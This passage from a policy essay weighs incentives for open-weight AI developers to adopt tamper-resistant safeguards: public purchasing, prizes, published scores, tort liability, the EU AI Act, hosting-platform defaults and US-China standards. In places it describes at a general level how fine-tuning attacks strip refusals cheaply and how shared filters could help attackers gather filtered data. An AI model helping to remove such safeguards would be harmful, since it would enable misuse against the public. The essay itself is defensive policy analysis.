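Sharing filters could help attackers, because a classifier that is good at finding dangerous biology papers could be used to collect the texts that a filtered model lacks. Developers could share such tools privately, but this might leave out smaller companies. No one has to use a free method, so research mainly helps with commercial failure. It reduces displacement only if rivals choose to adopt the cheaper safeguard.

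### Prizes and public purchasing

In an advance market commitment, a government promises to pay for a product that doesn't exist yet if someone delivers one that meets stated criteria. Hedlin proposed one in September 2026 for American developers of leading open-weight models. The criteria would cover performance and safety, and the government would take no stake in the companies. He thinks the commitment would have to be worth tens of billions of dollars.

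A developer that values a safeguard at 10 (r = 10) is still 15.1 short of breaking even when x is 1. A payment slightly above 15.1 would make adoption worthwhile whatever its rival did, so it can help a lone adopter. The payment must depend on the safeguard, because if developers could win the same money without one, both would be richer but adopting would still cost 25.1.

The terms of a government payment for models with safeguards would be hard to get right. If "safety" were defined loosely, ordinary refusals could be enough to qualify. A strict performance criterion might exclude a model because its safeguard makes it less capable. Paying on delivery would require officials to know already whether a safeguard will last, and even developers have often misjudged this about their own safeguards. The government could hold back part of the money for a year while outsiders attacked the model.

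Governments can also reward developers that adopt safeguards by buying their models. Suppose public agencies that would otherwise divide their spending evenly buy only models with durable safeguards. To replace all of a lone adopter's lost sales, these agencies would have to account for about 32 percent of the market when x is 1, but only 5 percent when x is 0.1. Public purchasing could therefore support a cheap safeguard much more easily than an expensive one.

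Hedlin wants to build on the Genesis Open Models Initiative, which the U.S. Department of Energy (2026) launched in August to produce open-weight models for science. The first is Genesis-Science-1, developed with the company Arcee. He proposes that agencies that need customised, self-hosted models give preference to secure American open models over closed ones. The government already has some experience as a customer for open models. In May, Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026) reported that Reflection AI, an American open-weight developer, would provide models to the national laboratories.

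The initiative does not yet reward durable safeguards. It asks for models with a clear record of where they came from. On its application portal, the U.S. Department of Energy lists five stages of review for contributions: scientific fit, rights and handling, readiness of experts and evaluations, technical integration, and final selection. None is specifically about safeguards in the weights. For Genesis-Science-1, the department says that people will approve decisions involving safety and that the system will not have blanket access to the department's computers. Those precautions protect the department's own use of the model, but they won't apply when somebody else downloads the weights.

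Adding a safeguard requirement could be awkward because the initiative is meant to serve biology, among other fields, and its users would include some of the specialists who lose most from data filtering. The department could publish a filtered model and give vetted laboratories access to an unfiltered one, but it would have to pay for both. Funding for the wider Genesis Mission is already a sensitive subject. Zhang (2026) reports in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* that the mission's head, Darío Gil, rejected claims that his office was diverting research funds to it.

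Hedlin also suggests that closed-model companies sell American open-weight developers the right to train on outputs from closed models. This could make up for some of the capability that a model loses because of a safeguard. But the outputs could also teach the model dangerous material that its developer had filtered out, so someone would have to filter the outputs too.

### What business customers want

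Businesses could reward the first developers to adopt safeguards by choosing their models, but there is little evidence that businesses would pay for tamper resistance. Hedlin mentions price, customisation and control of data as reasons businesses like open weights, but not resistance to misuse.

However, in Casper and colleagues' survey of ten developers, IBM, which sells mainly to businesses, gave the fullest account of curating its training data for safety. Its customers may well value this, but they may be worried about offensive answers or legal trouble, and a filter for dangerous virology would do little to prevent either.

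IBM, Alibaba and NVIDIA have also released separate models that screen inputs and outputs. Such a filter suits a bank, for example, because the bank can choose what its customer chatbot blocks and change those choices later. A tamper-resistant safeguard mainly protects the public from what other people do with their copies of the model. A safeguard that also kept the bank's own fine-tuning from accidentally weakening the chatbot's refusals would benefit the bank directly, and developers might find it easier to sell.

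Businesses pay for protection against models that could harm them. Özcan and colleagues describe Guardian, a Protect AI tool that scans models for hidden backdoors and other security flaws. Palo Alto Networks, a large security firm, was buying Protect AI in mid-2025. This shows that there is a market for models that are safe to install, which is different from a market for models that are hard to misuse.

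### Published tamper-resistance scores

Customers who care about tamper resistance cannot judge it from a model's answers. A published tamper-resistance score would let them compare models, and a government could also use the score in a contract or the rules of a prize.

Casper and colleagues say there is no standard way to run these tests, and they worry that developers could game them with superficial safeguards. Counting training steps can also make protection look stronger than it is. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of training, which amounts to roughly $100 of computing. A useful score would estimate the attacker's total cost, including the cost of finding suitable data, and report the most successful of many attacks. It would also show how much the safeguard reduces the model's capabilities and hinders legitimate fine-tuning, since a model can be very hard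 to misuse because it performs poorly at every task.

Every model in TamperBench failed against at least one attack, so publishing results today would give most developers little to advertise. Scores will help a lone adopter once its safeguard is clearly better than its rivals' and it has customers who care about the difference.

An independent tester can score any open-weight model without the developer's help, so a rival can't avoid the comparison by declining to take part. But Casper and colleagues note that some major developers discourage good-faith safety testing through legal terms or technical obstacles. Promising not to sue such testers would cost developers very little.

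Claims about training data are harder to check because developers rarely publish the data. In principle, a developer could prove cryptographically that it had left out certain material without revealing what it did use, but doing so for a model with billions of parameters currently takes far too much computation.

Misusers could also use public scores to find the models that are easiest to modify. This is a disadvantage, but probably a small one while thousands of models without refusals are available and labelled as such.

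### Liability for released weights

Tamirisa and colleagues offer a legal reason to adopt tamper-resistant safeguards. General tort law, which governs compensation for harm, requires developers to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm. A developer may have failed in that duty if criminals can easily adapt its model to do critical damage. The researchers cite no case or statute.

Liability would make it more expensive to go without a safeguard. If a developer without one faced a 1 percent chance of paying damages of 1,000, its expected loss would be 10, and the benefit it needed from adopting would fall from 25.1 to 15.1. But a developer that adopted the safeguard would still lose users, and one unwilling to accept either that loss or the liability might keep its next model closed.

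A well-known American test of negligence shows how competition could affect such a case. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a defendant is negligent if it omits a precaution when:

B < P × L

B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the harm. The formula assumes that the precaution would prevent the harm, but a safeguard on one open model prevents only part of it, because some misusers would switch to another model.

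Suppose misuse of a model causes expected harm of 100 and displacement is 90 percent. A perfect safeguard would prevent harm of 10. If the burden is what a lone adopter loses in the payoff model, a safeguard with an x of 1 has a burden of 25.1 and is not worth requiring, but one with an x of 0.1 has a burden of 4.5 and is worth requiring. Courts don't usually calculate so literally, but a developer that omitted low-burden data filtering would be harder to defend than one that omitted TAR. Either developer could also argue that the criminal would have caused the same harm with a rival's model.

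No court appears to have applied the reasonable-care argument to released weights. Recent lawsuits concern models that companies run themselves. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) describes a suit in which a public interest law group seeks to hold OpenAI responsible for what its agents did. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that, in a Florida case over a mass shooting, OpenAI said it could not have known what a ChatGPT user was planning. An open-weight developer knows even less about individual users. But it would struggle to argue that it could not foresee that people would remove the model's refusals, because people do this often and openly.

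In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care against catastrophic misuse, including misuse of fine-tuned versions. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports a more recent proposal from a bipartisan group of US senators that would make makers and users of advanced models civilly and criminally liable.

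Liability would be hard to enforce against foreign developers. An American who won a case against Moonshot might be unable to collect if the company had few assets in the United States, and its weights would remain online. Liability that affected only American developers could push both customers and people who misuse models towards Chinese ones. Chinese law may eventually put some pressure on Chinese developers to adopt safeguards. Yablonskaya (2026) explains in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* that under the approach of China's Supreme People's Court, providers of generative AI software can be liable for harm only if they are at fault. According to official commentary, greater autonomy raises the duty of care that developers and providers owe. A Chinese court could in theory treat a missing safeguard as a fault.

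### Legal duties on the most capable models

A law that requires every developer to add a safeguard removes the disadvantage of adopting it first. The two developers in the payoff model would again have equally good products and split the market. But the law may have to cover nearly every comparable model to prevent much misuse.

Suppose 100 misusers are spread evenly over ten equally good open models, and the law requires some of them to have a safeguard that nobody can remove. The table shows how many misusers stop, depending on how many of the blocked misusers can switch to a model the law doesn't cover.

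| Models covered | Misusers stopped at 90 percent displacement | Misusers stopped at 30 percent displacement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 35 |
| 9 | 9 | 63 |
| 10 | 100 | 100 |

With 90 percent displacement, covering nine models out of ten accomplishes very little. A lower displacement rate is more realistic if the law covers the most capable models and leaves out much weaker ones. A duty limited to the leading models can therefore work well, as long as it applies to every leading developer.

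The EU has the most developed rules of this kind. Its AI Act places the heaviest duties for general-purpose models on developers of models with "systemic risk", which it presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ calculations. Open-weight developers are exempt from some of the Act's paperwork, but above this threshold they lose the exemption and must also test the model, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. The Act applies to any company that puts models on the EU market, wherever it is based, and set August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission can impose fines.

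The Act does not mention tamper resistance. The voluntary Code of Practice comes closer, calling for safeguards that are robust enough under adversarial pressure, such as fine-tuning attacks. Developers are to consider how they release the model, which should mean a higher standard for open weights. Özcan and colleagues note that the code encourages developers to concentrate on safeguards before release because they can't monitor downloaded copies. But the code sets no minimum level of durability, so a developer with a fairly weak safeguard could claim to comply. Özcan and colleagues mention reports in July 2025 that Mistral, the French open-weight developer, had committed to the code.

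The main objection is that a fine cannot remove a model from the internet. A developer with no business in Europe might ignore the rules, or it might exclude Europeans in its licence, as Meta did with the image-reading Llama 4 models. Law-abiding European companies would then lose access to the model while criminals went on using it.

### Defaults on hosting platforms

Hosting sites could influence developers' choices without a new law. Hugging Face might show tamper-resistance scores beside download counts, or list models with durable safeguards first when a user looks for something to fine-tune. If a higher listing made up for half of the quality lost, a lone adopter with an x of 1 would keep 37.8 percent of the market instead of 26.9 percent. Nobody has tested whether a default ranking would have nearly that large an effect.

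A platform could also remove derivatives made to evade safeguards. Casper and colleagues say that Hugging Face can already struggle to find and remove models that break its rules. Uploaders can hide which model a derivative came from, and tracing ancestry across the whole site would take millions of comparisons with current methods. Automated scanning is more practical. Guardian has already found security flaws in thousands of models through its connection with Hugging Face, though scanning for missing refusals would require running each model and examining its answers.

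Hosting platforms also compete with each other, so if Hugging Face hid popular models that lack durable safeguards, people who use those models could go to Alibaba's ModelScope. Ranking safeguarded models higher can help the only developer to adopt safeguards win legitimate users. But removing unsafeguarded models will do little to prevent misuse unless most hosting sites take part, because a misuser needs only one copy from anywhere.

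### Common standards for the United States and China

Most of the leading open models are Chinese, so rules that cover only American and European developers would leave good alternatives for people who want to misuse a model. The Chinese government could restrict these models on its own. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) argues that it could have stopped the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so it must not have considered them an unacceptable risk.

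China also gains a good deal from open releases, which Webster says bring international goodwill, business for Chinese cloud services, investment and talent for startups, and pressure on American companies' prices. Xi Jinping called for more openness in a July 2026 speech, but he also called for security and control, and Webster thinks the government has not settled how to balance them. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will lead to a crackdown on open models, because the state already monitors the platforms dissidents would need to reach the public. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are a more plausible trigger. Shen (2026) quotes Mark Witzke, who studies technology policy at the University of California San Diego and thinks China may decide that open models are too dangerous to release as they approach the most capable closed ones in hacking and biology.

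In October, Beijing moved to tighten controls on AI exports. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that a draft list of controlled technologies added 23 related to AI. The list would ban the export of core technology from large models trained on sensitive national data. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) explains that the controls would apply to transferring a model abroad or running it on foreign servers, but not to foreigners' use of a hosted service. They are therefore more likely to affect open-weight releases than paid access.

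So far the releases have continued. Within a week of the draft, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed open releases and overseas licensing, according to *DeepSeek、MiniMax已完成开源和海外授权使用* (Yicai, 2026). In late November, *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (People's Daily, 2026) praised Moonshot for publishing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The state newspaper would be unlikely to do so if the government were about to end such releases.

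The registration step could still become useful for safety. If developers have to register a model before releasing it abroad, the government could require a durable safeguard at the same time. The current purpose of the controls, however, is to keep core technology from leaving the country.

Diplomacy has produced less. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reports that the two governments agreed in September to create a channel for discussing AI incidents and planned a dialogue on AI for November. The channel sets no standard for safeguards, but it could help build support for one if both countries began reporting attacks that used the same open models.

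Open weights would make a common standard fairly easy to check, since each government could run an agreed set of attacks on the other country's models without inspecting its laboratories. Agreement would be easier if the standard started with safeguards that don't make models noticeably worse, such as filtering out dangerous biology. Agreeing on safeguards against hacking would be harder, because both governments may want that capability for themselves.

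People could keep misusing older models such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, so a standard would prevent little misuse until later models were considerably more capable.
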